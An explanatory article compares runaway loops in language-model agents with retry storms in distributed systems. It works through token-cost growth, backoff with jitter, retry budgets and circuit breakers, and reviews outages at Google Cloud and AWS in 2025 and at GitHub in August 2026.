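# Runaway Loops in Language-Model Agents and Retry Storms in Software Systems

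## Agent loops, retries and how each uses up resources

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly selects an action based on the results of earlier ones. People use agents to fix code, search documents and operate other software. In a runaway loop, an agent keeps acting without making useful progress, and no effective stopping condition ends the run. The loop can produce a large bill, leave processes running that nobody shuts down, or flood another service with requests.

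A similar, older failure occurs in large server systems. When a request to a server fails, the software that sent it usually sends it again. If the request failed because the server was overloaded, the retry adds to the load, so more requests fail and are sent again. This is a retry storm, a kind of cascading failure. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback. Engineers have remedies for such failures, and people who build agents have started to borrow them.

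The borrowing makes sense to the extent that retry storms and agent loops share a mechanism. Outages at Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and GitHub in 2025 and 2026 resemble agent incidents from the same years, but some of that resemblance may be superficial. If the same kind of feedback drives the repetition in both, the same kind of intervention should break it. However, two systems can each repeat an action a thousand times for unrelated reasons. A retry storm needs a server that does worse as requests pile up, while an agent can repeat a useless action against a healthy server even when every call succeeds.

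### One turn of an agent

Each turn starts with a context, the text that the model receives at that step. It normally holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the record of earlier steps. The model reads all of it and produces output, which may include a tool call. This is a request for other software to do something, such as run a search, execute a shell command or write to a database. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only emits a structured request, and other code carries it out. The program around the model then appends the result to the context and sends the enlarged context back to the model to begin the next turn.

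Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file.

1. The model asks for a shell command that runs the tests. The program runs it, and three failures come back.
2. The model asks to read the source file and the test file, and the program adds their contents to the context.
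3. The model asks for an edit and then for another run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model writes a short message that the bug is fixed, with no tool call in it.

The loop ends when the fourth step contains no tool call. No separate part of the program checks whether the agent has made progress or finished the work. Programmers can limit the number of turns or the cost, but Anthropic's kit sets no limit on either by default.

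Sources define "turn" differently. Anthropic counts each round trip between model and tools as one turn, which is the count that matters for cost. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, and notes that one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of turns

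Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about four characters of English, and providers usually bill by the token. The program resends the record of earlier steps at every turn, so the agent's operator pays for the same text repeatedly.

Suppose the context starts at c tokens and each turn adds g tokens of model output and tool results. The first turn reads c tokens, the second reads c + g, the third c + 2g, and turn number N reads c + (N − 1)g. Added up, N turns read

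Nc + gN(N − 1)/2 tokens.

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. With a starting context of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 new tokens per turn, an agent reads a total of 145,000 tokens over ten turns. Over a hundred turns it reads 5.95 million, which is 41 times as many.

A thousand tokens per turn is a modest assumption. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 25,000 for a large page of documentation. If an agent opens the large page on turn 5 of a 100-turn run, it will read the page again on each of the 95 remaining turns, so that one tool call adds nearly 2.4 million tokens to the total.

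Providers partly offset this with prompt caching. They store the results of processing the start of a prompt, then reuse them and charge less if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This works well for agents because each new prompt is the previous one with something added at the end. Bolin points out that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. The price still grows faster than linearly, because the provider charges for a token every time it reads it from the cache.

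The price of reading cached text varies by model. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest current models, lists $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, or one fortieth as much. On most older Claude models, the cached price is a tenth of the normal one. Anthropic generally charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text in the cache for five minutes. The costs below apply that rate to the example on Fable 5.2 and leave out the separate charge for text the model writes.

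| Turns | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 145,000 | $1.16 | $0.22 |
| 100 | 5.95 million | $47.60 | $2.26 |
| 500 | 129.75 million | $1,038.00 | $30.94 |

Caching cuts the cost at 100 turns by about 95%. The cost still has a quadratic term, but its coefficient is smaller, so growth looks linear at first. Going from 10 turns to 100 multiplies the cached cost by about ten, but going from 100 to 500 multiplies it by almost fourteen. Caching saves a smaller share at the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, which lists cached input at $1 per million tokens and uncached input at $10. The same 100 turns would cost about $7.20 with caching and $59.50 without it. OpenAI also doubles the input and cache rates for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens, a length the example reaches on its 264th turn.

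The discount applies only if the text exactly matches what was cached and the cache has not expired. Changing the list of tools mid-conversation breaks the match. An early bug in Codex also broke it by listing some tools in an inconsistent order. With the five-minute cache, an agent that checks on a slow job every ten minutes would pay to store the entire context again at each check, because the cache would have expired.

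The context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, limits how far the context can grow. Anthropic's recent models have a window of a million tokens. As the context approaches the limit, the agent program replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. This keeps the tokens used per turn from growing forever, so over a very long run the total rises roughly in proportion to the number of turns, though each turn still uses many tokens. But compaction also removes a crude stopping point, since a full window would otherwise end the run. Anthropic also warns that the summary may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation, which could include an instruction to give up after three failures.

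### What a retry does to a server

A client is any program that sends requests to another program. It waits for an answer up to a maximum time, called the timeout. If it gets an error or no answer in that time, it sends the request again, which is called a retry. Retries usually work. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide in the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that large systems seldom fail as a unit. More often, a small share of requests fail, or all of them fail briefly, and a second attempt succeeds.

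Retries can make an overload worse. Google's chapter gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later along with 10,100 new requests, so 10,200 arrive and 200 fail. The next second, 10,300 arrive and 300 fail. The excess grows every second even though the number of users hasn't changed, and a shrinking share of the server's work is useful. Cutting new traffic to 9,000 requests a second may not end the overload if the server spends much of its effort on requests that will fail anyway. Engineers use the term metastable failure for an overload that sustains itself after the original trigger has passed.

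Timeouts also waste work because the server may keep working on a request after the client has stopped waiting. In another of Google's examples, the client waits ten seconds, but the request spends eleven seconds in a queue before the server starts on it. By then the client has given up on the answer and may already have sent a duplicate request. A request that timed out may also have charged the card or created the record, so Amazon's engineers advise designing operations to be idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once.

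Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose a click runs a script in a web page that calls a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which queries a database. The script, the front end and the back end each make up to four attempts. If the database is failing, the back end queries it four times for each request it receives. The front end sends the back end four requests for each call from the script, which makes 16 queries, and the script calls the front end four times, which makes 64 queries from one click. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a deeper case, in which five layers with three tries each multiply the load on the database by 243.

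Those are worst cases, in which every attempt fails. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, give a more general bound. If each attempt fails with probability p, and each of d layers makes up to n retries after its first attempt, the load at the bottom grows by at most

((1 − pⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − p))ᵈ.

With three layers, three retries per layer and half of all attempts failing (p = 0.5), the bound is about 6.6. As p approaches 1, the bound approaches 64, the figure in the worked case.

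Even this overstates the rise in load in their simulation of a chain of five services. In the worst scenario, where 60% of requests failed at three of the five services, the formula allowed load to rise more than tenfold. Measured load rose only 34%, mainly because full queues turned requests away. Retries still did harm: 55.4% of requests succeeded without them, but only 41.5% succeeded with ordinary retries that included pauses between attempts. The multiplied figures are therefore poor forecasts of load, but a server near its limit can get into difficulty with far less than 64 times the traffic.

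Mehan and Saluja also searched 200 popular open-source Python projects to see how programmers set up retries. They found 113 retry settings in production code, of which 31% retried with no delay and one randomized the delay. The sample is narrow because all 113 came from 23 projects and the search missed many retries that programmers wrote by hand.

### Where the decision to repeat comes from

In the web example, all the repetition comes from prewritten code. An agent system can decide to repeat work in three places, and when these are nested, the repetitions can multiply in the same way.

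The lowest level is the client library, ready-made code that handles communication with a service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a library in which every client automatically retries errors that look temporary, such as a dropped connection or a rejection because too many requests have arrived. A programmer who uses it gets retries without writing code for them. The library resends the same request and can count its attempts exactly.

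The program around the model sits above the library. It may call the model again because the last output did not fit a required format, restart a step that raised an error, or pass a task back to another agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists explicit loops, repair code, workflow cycles and delegation between agents among the causes of such repetition. The program can also count repetitions if it is written to do so, and it has access to more information than the library, such as how many turns have passed and what they have cost.

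The model itself can also retry. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* reports that after an invalid tool request, Claude will try two or three more times with corrections before apologizing to the user. That figure describes the model's behavior, unlike a retry count in a library, which code enforces. The model's next attempt depends on the text in its context and may differ from the last. The model may reword a search, change an argument or switch to another tool, so a counter that counts only identical requests can miss the repetition.

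Refusing a call does not necessarily end the repetition in an agent loop either, because the model can act on an error message that would make an ordinary program stop. When Anthropic's agent software blocks a tool call, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

The resources a retry uses also depend on where it happens. If a library resends a small database query, it adds only one more query. If the model decides to try again, the agent takes another turn and rereads the whole conversation, which is 110,000 tokens after 100 turns in the earlier example. The blogger Pan makes this point about retries that replay the conversation in *Retry Budgets for LLM Agents*, and warns that agents often stack retries, where a library retries inside a tool, other software retries the tool, and the agent loop retries the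 whole step. When the failing service is the one that runs the model, even a library's retry can resend the full context.

### What runs out

A retry storm uses up server capacity, which is the processing time, memory and connections that let a service answer requests. Everyone who depends on the service shares this capacity, and it usually comes back when the load falls far enough.

A shared allowance can run out even when the servers have spare capacity. Providers limit how many requests an account can send per minute or how much it can use per week, so one looping agent can use up the share that colleagues or other agents were counting on. The allowance resets with time, and some plans also let customers pay for more. Anthropic, for example, offers organizations usage credits that cover use beyond what the plan includes, so a loop that has used up the allowance can start spending money.

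Money spent during a runaway loop is not recovered when the loop stops. Much of it goes to tokens, but tools can add their own charges, such as the $10 per 1,000 searches for Anthropic's web search. Later turns also cost more than earlier ones because the context keeps growing, at least until compaction shortens it.

The last resource is human attention. An agent can stop and ask a person to approve each risky tool call, but every request takes some of that person's time. Automatic approval saves that time, but then somebody else has to notice that the agent is still running, read what it produced and clean up after it. Monitoring graphs show a server's capacity but generally don't show whether anyone is still paying attention.

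### The remedies

Some of these remedies act on the client, some on the server, and some on an account or a single run of an agent.

- Backoff with jitter makes a client wait longer after each failed attempt, with a random part in the wait so that many clients do not retry together. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes it as part of the default mode of the company's libraries.
- A retry budget caps retries as a share of first attempts. Google also uses the term for a fixed number, such as 60 retries a minute in one server process, after which a failed request simply fails.
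- A rate limit caps requests or tokens per unit of time.
- A usage limit caps the total use that a plan or account allows in a period.
- A spending cap is a limit in money or tokens on a task, an access key or an account. Some caps stop the work, and others only send an alert.
- A step limit is the maximum number of model turns or tool calls in one run.
- A circuit breaker is a switch that stops calls to a failing service for a while, then lets a test call through to see whether the service has recovered.
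- Load shedding means refusing some work so that a server can complete the rest. A server might reject new requests outright once a set number are already in progress.
- A watchdog is a separate monitor that stops, restarts or removes a component that seems stuck or unhealthy.

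## Google Cloud and AWS in 2025: recovery traffic that prolonged two outages

Google and Amazon both publish advice on these remedies, yet in 2025 each had a major outage that continued for hours after engineers had repaired the original fault. At Google, programs that were restarting then overloaded a database because they had no randomized backoff. At AWS, a server-management system could not get through its backlog, and then automatic health checks took working capacity out of service.

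### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Every request to a Google Cloud service goes through a program called Service Control, which checks that the sender has permission and has not exceeded a quota. Google runs copies of it in each region (a group of data centers in one area). The copies in a region read their rules from a shared table in Spanner, Google's distributed database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google sends rule changes to every region almost immediately.

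*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page run by Google's customer Ventrata, reprints Google's full incident report, which traces the fault to code that Google added to Service Control on May 29. The code checked a new kind of quota policy and crashed if the policy had blank fields. Google installed it one region at a time, which normally exposes a bad release before it spreads, but the faulty lines never ran during the rollout because no policy used the new check yet. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields was added and reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

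Engineers started work within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes of the start, they had used the new code's off switch to disable it everywhere. Smaller regions recovered first. Customers learned little during this time because the outage had also taken down Google's status page. GitLab's *Incident Review*, a log from a company that hosts software projects, records Google's first public acknowledgement at 18:49 UTC, just over an hour after the crashes began. It lists every location except us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, as recovered by 20:00 UTC, two and a quarter hours after the crashes began.

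In us-central1, turning off the faulty code led to a second failure. As Service Control's tasks (its running copies) restarted, they overloaded the Spanner table they all used. Google called this a herd effect and wrote that Service Control lacked the randomized exponential backoff that would have avoided it. Engineers slowed the creation of new tasks and moved some traffic to databases that span several regions. The region took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), which used measurements from outside Google, found that problems at services such as Spotify and Fitbit had mostly ended by 20:40 UTC, though some Google products needed up to another hour to clear backlogs.

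Google published no figures for the number of tasks or the load on the table, so it is hard to tell how much time backoff would have saved. Backoff spaces out attempts after a failure, but it doesn't space out the first read that each restarted task makes, and in a large region those first reads alone could be a heavy load. Throttling task creation spaced out the first reads as well.

Google promised to check that its systems use randomized exponential backoff. Most of its other promises concerned the original fault. It would put changes to critical programs behind switches that are off by default, and spread global data gradually enough to catch errors. It would also make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through if one of its checks breaks.

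Retries appeared again in a Google incident report fourteen months later. On August 20, 2026, fiber maintenance cut network capacity in Google's us-west1 region for over two hours. The preliminary report by Google Cloud (2026) listed "cascading retries" as one way the damage spread, and the final report mentioned increased retry volume. Neither report named missing backoff as a cause, and even well-spaced retries add traffic, which the network had less capacity to carry. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether Google kept its promise.

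### AWS, October 20, 2025

The AWS outage began in the company's Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the network addresses of servers. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS records automatically. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which servers should receive traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently.

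AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two Enactors left the directory entry empty:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it. Delays forced it to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor picked up one of the newest, applied it everywhere and started to delete old plans.
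3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check that the plan was newer was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. That removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could update.

The first Enactor retried each update until it succeeded, as AWS had designed it to, but it checked only once whether the update was still worth making.

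Engineers had to repair the entry by hand. DynamoDB was back by 2:40 a.m., but the effects on other services lasted until the afternoon.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., October 19 | DynamoDB's directory entry becomes empty |
| 2:25 a.m., October 20 | Engineers finish restoring the entry |
| 4:14 a.m. | They throttle the server-management system and begin restarting parts of it |
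| 5:28 a.m. | That system is in contact with all its servers again |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover |
| 10:36 a.m. | New servers get their network settings at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | AWS can start new servers normally, without throttling |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

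### Work that expired before it was finished

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical machines that host them and holds a lease on each one, a temporary claim that it renews by checking the machine every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start a new one on a machine without a lease.

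When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew leases across the region. There were so many machines that the work timed out before it finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it.

A hypothetical example shows how a queue can reach that state. Suppose a manager can process 100 leases a minute, each request expires after five minutes, and 5,000 requests arrive at once. The manager completes 500 in time. The other 4,500 expire, and a new request for each one joins the back of the queue. If the manager still spends time on expired requests, it needs 45 minutes to get through them. By then the replacements have expired too, so it never renews another lease, even though it is working at full speed. If only 500 requests were added every five minutes, the manager would process all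 5,000 in 50 minutes.

AWS engineers used a similar remedy. They limited incoming work and restarted selected hosts, which emptied their queues, and the manager then renewed the leases. DynamoDB's fault had lasted 2 hours 37 minutes, but the manager took another three hours to recover, which makes this a metastable failure.

This is also a runaway control loop. A control loop is software that repeatedly measures a condition and acts to correct it, as a thermostat does. It runs away when its actions worsen that condition. Here the condition was a missing lease, and the software responded by queuing another attempt. More attempts slowed the queue, so more leases stayed missing. A language-model agent can repeat an action even when doing so doesn't worsen the problem.

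Restarts helped AWS recover. Its engineers limited new work and then restarted only some hosts at a time, which discarded requests that were no longer useful. At Google, restarts added to the problem by creating new requests, all for the same table.

### Health checks that removed working capacity

Once EC2 could start new servers again, a program called Network Manager had to send them their network settings. It had built up its own backlog overnight, so new servers started before they could communicate properly. This caused incorrect results in the health checks on AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming connections over many servers.

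A health check is a simple watchdog that regularly tests each component and takes any that fail out of service. During the outage, AWS put new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, and some checks failed even though the components they tested were healthy. The system repeatedly removed capacity from DNS when a check failed and put it back when the next one succeeded. This switching added load to the health-check system and slowed it down. The delays triggered automatic failover, which took capacity out of service across whole availability zones (separate groups of data centers within a region).

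Removing a healthy server shifts its traffic to the remaining servers. If ten servers each run at 70% of capacity and a watchdog removes three, the other seven reach full capacity. Removing a fourth overloads the rest. They may then answer health checks too slowly and be removed as well, though AWS did not report that its load balancers reached this stage. AWS reported connection errors wherever the remaining capacity was too small.

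Engineers ended these errors by disabling automatic failover, which returned all the healthy capacity to service. They turned it back on shortly after EC2 recovered. AWS also promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. Health checks could still trigger a mistaken failover, but it could not remove as much capacity.

Other automatic repairs went wrong because they needed new servers while EC2 was having trouble launching them. After health checks failed, automatic systems terminated servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, leaving parts of it short of capacity. Redshift, a service for analyzing data, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. The replacements could not start, and the unfinished repairs made some clusters unavailable until early on October 21.

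On the other hand, the program that fetches queued messages for Lambda failed and did not recover automatically. AWS restored it at 4:40 a.m., more than two hours after restoring DynamoDB's DNS entry. A working watchdog might have shortened that part of the outage. Whether a restart helps depends on what is broken and whether a replacement is available, and a health check usually doesn't test for either.

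AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race between the Enactors. For EC2, it promised to test the recovery process at scale and to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue. The limit would automate some of what engineers had started doing by hand at 4:14 a.m.

### How backoff with jitter works

AWS's promised throttle limits work where it arrives. The remedy that Google found missing acts on the programs that send it. In exponential backoff, a client doubles its wait after each failed attempt, up to a maximum called the cap. Jitter makes the wait random. The usual reference is a blog post by an Amazon engineer, Brooker (2015), in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*. Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java* gives the formula for the variant known as full jitter:

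wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2ⁿ))

Here n is the number of retries already made, and random picks any value in the range with equal probability. With a base of one second and a cap of 20 seconds, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, then 20 seconds for every later retry. Without jitter, every client waits the maximum time before each retry.

Suppose 100 clients fail at the same moment, and the server stays down, so every retry fails too. The table shows when the clients retry.

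| Retry | Without jitter | With full jitter | Expected retries in the busiest second, with jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 100 at 1 second | Between 0 and 1 second | 100 |
| 2 | All 100 at 3 seconds | Between 0 and 3 seconds | 50 |
| 3 | All 100 at 7 seconds | Between 0 and 7 seconds | 25 |
| 4 | All 100 at 15 seconds | Between 0 and 15 seconds | 12.5 |
| 5 | All 100 at 31 seconds | Between 0 and 31 seconds | 6.25 |

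Doubling the wait without jitter moves the bursts of retries further apart but leaves each one as large as the last. Jitter without doubling would keep sending 100 requests into every short window. With both, the number of a round's retries that arrive in its busiest second halves from one round to the next. The total number of retries in that second can be somewhat higher because, with jitter, one client's third retry may arrive alongside another's fourth.

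In this example, the server recovers after ten seconds and can then handle 20 requests a second and hold only 20 at a time. Without jitter, it sits idle until second 15, when all 100 clients retry together. It accepts 20 and rejects 80. The rejected clients retry at seconds 31, 51, 71 and 91, and 20 more succeed each time. The last clients get through 81 seconds after the server recovered, although it could have served everyone in five seconds. With full jitter, about 16 requests arrive in the first second after recovery and fewer in each later second. Nearly every client succeeds within 20 seconds.

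Full jitter halves the average wait, so each client makes about four failed retries instead of three in the ten seconds before recovery. Some programmers prefer equal jitter, which fixes half of the wait and randomizes the other half, so that no client retries almost immediately. Decorrelated jitter picks a random wait between the base and three times the previous wait, up to the cap. Backoff without jitter performed so much worse in Amazon's simulations that it had to be left off the comparison charts, according to tianpan.co's *The thundering herd behind your 429s* (2026).

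Clients can also synchronize without an outage. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, Floyd and Jacobson (1994) studied the regular updates that routers send each other. In their simulations and analysis, traffic became synchronized abruptly, and adding a single router could cause this. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a similar problem with jobs that run every minute or at midnight, and recommends jitter for those too. Amazon keeps each machine's offset the same on every run, because engineers can diagnose an overload more easily if it follows a pattern.

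### The congestion collapse of 1986

Engineers learned to slow down retries after a failure on the early internet. In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the trouble to how computers used TCP, the rules for sending data reliably across the internet. A TCP sender resends any packet that is not acknowledged within a set time. Under heavy load, packet delays grew longer and more variable, but the standard method for setting the timer did not allow enough for this, so senders retransmitted packets that were only late. The duplicates added to the load on an already congested network, a failure that the network engineer John Nagle had earlier named congestion collapse.

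Jacobson and Karels described the growth of a queue with a short equation:

Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁

Lᵢ is the average queue length in one interval, N is the load from new traffic, and γ (gamma) is the fraction of the previous interval's load that carries over, including retransmissions. If γ is 0.5, the queue settles at 2N. If γ is above 1, the queue grows exponentially even though new traffic stays the same. The senders must then slow down at least as fast as the queue grows, which is why they double the wait each time instead of adding a fixed amount.

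After a timeout, the new version of TCP also halved the amount of data a sender could have in transit, then increased it slowly as acknowledgements came back. In a test with four transfers sharing one slow link, retransmissions fell from 4,000 of 11,000 packets without this rule to 89 of 8,281 with it. The improvement came from sending less, which is a stronger measure than only waiting longer before retransmitting.

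### What backoff assumes

Backoff works best when the overload is short, which Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, takes to mean about as long as clients are willing to wait. In a longer overload, the result depends on whether waiting reduces the total work. If a fixed group of programs each finish one request before starting the next, as TCP senders do, a delayed retry also delays their later requests, and the load falls. If a million people each visit a website once a day, delaying one visitor doesn't stop the next from arriving, so backoff only postpones the work. The postponed retries may even slow the recovery, because the server has to handle them as well as new requests. Jacobson and Karels noted in a footnote that even exponential backoff does not guarantee stability with an infinite number of users.

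The simulation by Mehan and Saluja supports the point about long overloads. In one test, the failure rate at two of five services rose from 10% to 70%. Clients that retried up to three times with backoff and jitter completed 55.1% of requests, while clients that never retried completed 65.4%. With a circuit breaker added, the retrying clients completed 63.7%. They waited 0.1 to 0.4 seconds (before jitter) between attempts, much less time than the failure lasted, so many retries had little chance of succeeding.

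Amazon therefore limits the number of retries as well as spacing them out. Its client libraries also give each client an allowance of retries, after which the client can retry only at a fixed rate. The server will refuse an invalid request however long the client waits, so the client should change the request or stop. In large systems, it can be hard to tell an invalid request from a temporary failure, because a request that is refused now may succeed once a recent change has reached every server.

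Backoff also depends on clients waiting as long as they should. A client that retries immediately can take capacity that others have left free, and the server usually cannot control the code its clients run. Backoff is even harder to enforce with agents, because a delay in one tool's library does not stop the model from calling another tool that sends requests to the same overloaded service.

Jacobson and Karels concluded that senders could prevent overload by slowing down but could not guarantee each other a fair share. They proposed that gateways, the machines that join networks, drop most of the packets from any computer that sent too much. This would work even if the computer's owner never installed the new version of TCP. In 2025, Google and AWS also had to limit the load themselves. Google slowed the creation of tasks, and AWS rejected requests to start new servers.

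## GitHub in August 2026: a retry storm on a platform filling with agents

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects. Programmers record each change to their code as a commit and propose a set of changes in a pull request, which others review and may merge. GitHub also runs Actions, a service that tests and builds code automatically, and sells Copilot, an AI assistant that can work as a coding agent. Overload disrupted these services on three days in August 2026. On August 17, part of the overload was a retry storm from an editor that GitHub's engineers couldn't switch off because it ran on programmers' own computers. By then, agents were starting a fast-growing share of the changes on GitHub, and the company said their work was the main reason its systems were under strain.

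### How the August 17 outage spread

In its root cause analysis, GitHub (2026) traced the failure to its Central US data center, where traffic had reached a new peak.

1. A sidecar, a helper program that handles network traffic for a copy of a service, reached its limit on simultaneous requests. GitHub's autoscaling should have added capacity, but its policy watched the load on the main service and ignored the sidecar's limits.
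2. Requests backed up and other components failed in turn. Eventually four load-balancer machines exhausted the number of network flows they could handle.
3. Those machines carried the traffic for authentication, the check on who is sending a request. Authentication slowed or failed, which caused errors in pull requests, Actions, Copilot and many other services.
4. GitHub's own software retried failed requests and overloaded internal load balancers.

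At the worst point, about 20% of requests to the website and the API (the interface that other programs use) failed, as did about half of downloads of project archives and raw files. Engineers moved some traffic to Northern Virginia, which handled it successfully. They then paused the load-balancing software on all four exhausted machines at once, and most services recovered immediately. At AWS, taking components out of service had made matters worse because many of them were healthy. GitHub could do without its four machines because they were failing the requests they received.

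| August 17 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:28 | Errors begin |
| 13:40 | GitHub posts its first public notice |
| 16:36 | Most services have recovered |
| About 18:03 | Actions recovers |
| 19:13 | GitHub reports improvement after partly disabling authentication retries |
| 21:02 | Copilot's token service recovers |
| 21:15 | GitHub closes the incident |

GitHub's root cause analysis puts the length of the outage at 7 hours 47 minutes, while the monthly availability report from GitHub (2026) puts it at 7 hours 35 minutes. Both figures end at 21:15, but the shorter one starts at the first public notice, twelve minutes after the errors began. The longer figure is therefore the better measure of how long users experienced errors.

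GitHub's accounts of the cause also seem to conflict. In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), chief technology officer Vladimir Fedorov wrote that no code or configuration change had caused the outage, but the root cause analysis names a misconfigured scaling policy. Both can be true if the policy had been wrong for some time and did no harm until traffic grew. Google's faulty code had similarly gone unused for two weeks before a blank policy triggered it.

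### The tenfold rise in token requests

Copilot took almost four and a half hours longer to recover than most of GitHub. A program that uses Copilot first needs an access token, a temporary credential, from the Copilot Token Service. During the outage, slow replies from one internal address triggered an existing bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The bug could make a single failed token operation generate many more requests and enter a retry loop. Requests to the token service rose from the usual 7,000–9,000 per second to 70,000–100,000.

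Those figures agree with GitHub's statement that the bug amplified traffic about tenfold. Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code* repeats GitHub's figures, so it doesn't confirm them independently. Copilot kept working for people who used it through GitHub's command-line tool or the GitHub App, which is some further evidence that particular clients were at fault, although those programs may also get their credentials differently.

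VS Code may not account for the whole increase. GitHub's gateway, which routes incoming requests to the right service, was also retrying authentication, and retries in two layers multiply. If the gateway sent each failed request twice, VS Code would have needed to send only five times its normal traffic to produce a tenfold increase. GitHub has not published how much each contributed.

The clients' retries had turned the overload into a metastable failure, so the token service stayed overloaded long after most of GitHub had recovered.

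### Blocking requests and readmitting them slowly

Engineers first reduced the gateway's retries so that each failure created less new traffic. They also had the load balancers answer token requests with a 403, the standard code for a refused request, instead of passing them to the token service. Many clients retry after a timeout or a server error but treat a 403 as final, so the 403s may also have stopped some of the loops.

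This was severe load shedding, because a blocked client couldn't get a token at all. Engineers then restored traffic one site at a time.

A hypothetical example shows why the slow return matters. Suppose a token service can answer 20,000 requests a second. Its clients normally send 8,000, but they send ten times as many when stuck in a retry loop. If all of them return at once, the service receives 80,000 requests a second and most fail, so the loop continues. If a tenth of the clients return first, they send at most 8,000. The service answers them all, the clients stop retrying, and their traffic falls to 800. The other tenths can then return one at a time in the same way. When the last tenth returns, it sends at most 8,000 requests a second while the rest send 7,200, so the total of at most 15,200 is still within the service's capacity.

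After the outage, Fedorov wrote that GitHub was applying consistent retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts to traffic between its services. Those measures would limit retries from the gateway but not from editors running on users' computers. GitHub promised a separate fix for VS Code and a review of retry limits and backoff in its clients.

### Jobs that no runner could take

The outage on August 6 lasted 10 hours 42 minutes. It began while GitHub was installing a new version of the service that turns incoming events, such as a new commit, into Actions jobs. Replacing the running copies briefly reduced capacity at one site, and traffic shifted to other sites that were already close to their limits. Sidecars ran short of processing time and memory, and errors spread across several clusters of servers. Engineers later rolled back the new version and confirmed that the changes in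 it had not caused the outage.

Engineers spent about two hours adding capacity and throttling incoming work. As the core services recovered, a bug slowed work through the backlog. Runners, the machines that carry out Actions jobs, were receiving jobs that GitHub's software had already revoked. A runner could not acquire a revoked job, but it kept trying instead of moving on to a valid one. GitHub called the result a "self-amplifying backlog". It did not explain the amplification, but longer queues may have led to more revoked jobs, which then tied up more runners.

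Backoff does not help with invalid requests, so the runners had to drop the job. A language-model agent must likewise give up on an action that cannot succeed. GitHub changed its software so that runners stopped trying to acquire invalid jobs. It also raised internal rate limits that were slowing the recovery, and engineers manually restored some of the runners on customers' own machines.

### August 26 and the missing circuit breaker

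On August 26, a burst of events during the daily traffic peak overloaded a database that GitHub Actions depends on. Jobs failed or waited in queues during the incident, which lasted 2 hours 50 minutes. Engineers switched to a standby copy of the database, which helped only briefly. They then throttled incoming events, but the first limits were slightly too high to protect the database fully. Once the database had recovered, they raised the limits in steps and watched the load after each one. GitHub noted that it had no automatic circuit breaker to throttle events when the database first showed signs of stress.

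A standard circuit breaker runs in the program that makes the calls and has three states. While it is closed, calls pass through and the breaker counts failures. If too many fail, it opens and rejects further calls without contacting the service. After a set time, it becomes half-open and lets a test call through. The breaker closes if the test call succeeds and opens again for another wait if it fails.

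Suppose a program makes ten calls a second to a database that is down for ten minutes. Without a breaker, it sends 6,000 calls that all fail. A breaker that opens after 20 failures and then tests the database every 30 seconds cuts that to about 40. The database receives fewer calls as it restarts, and the program's users get an error at once instead of waiting for a timeout.

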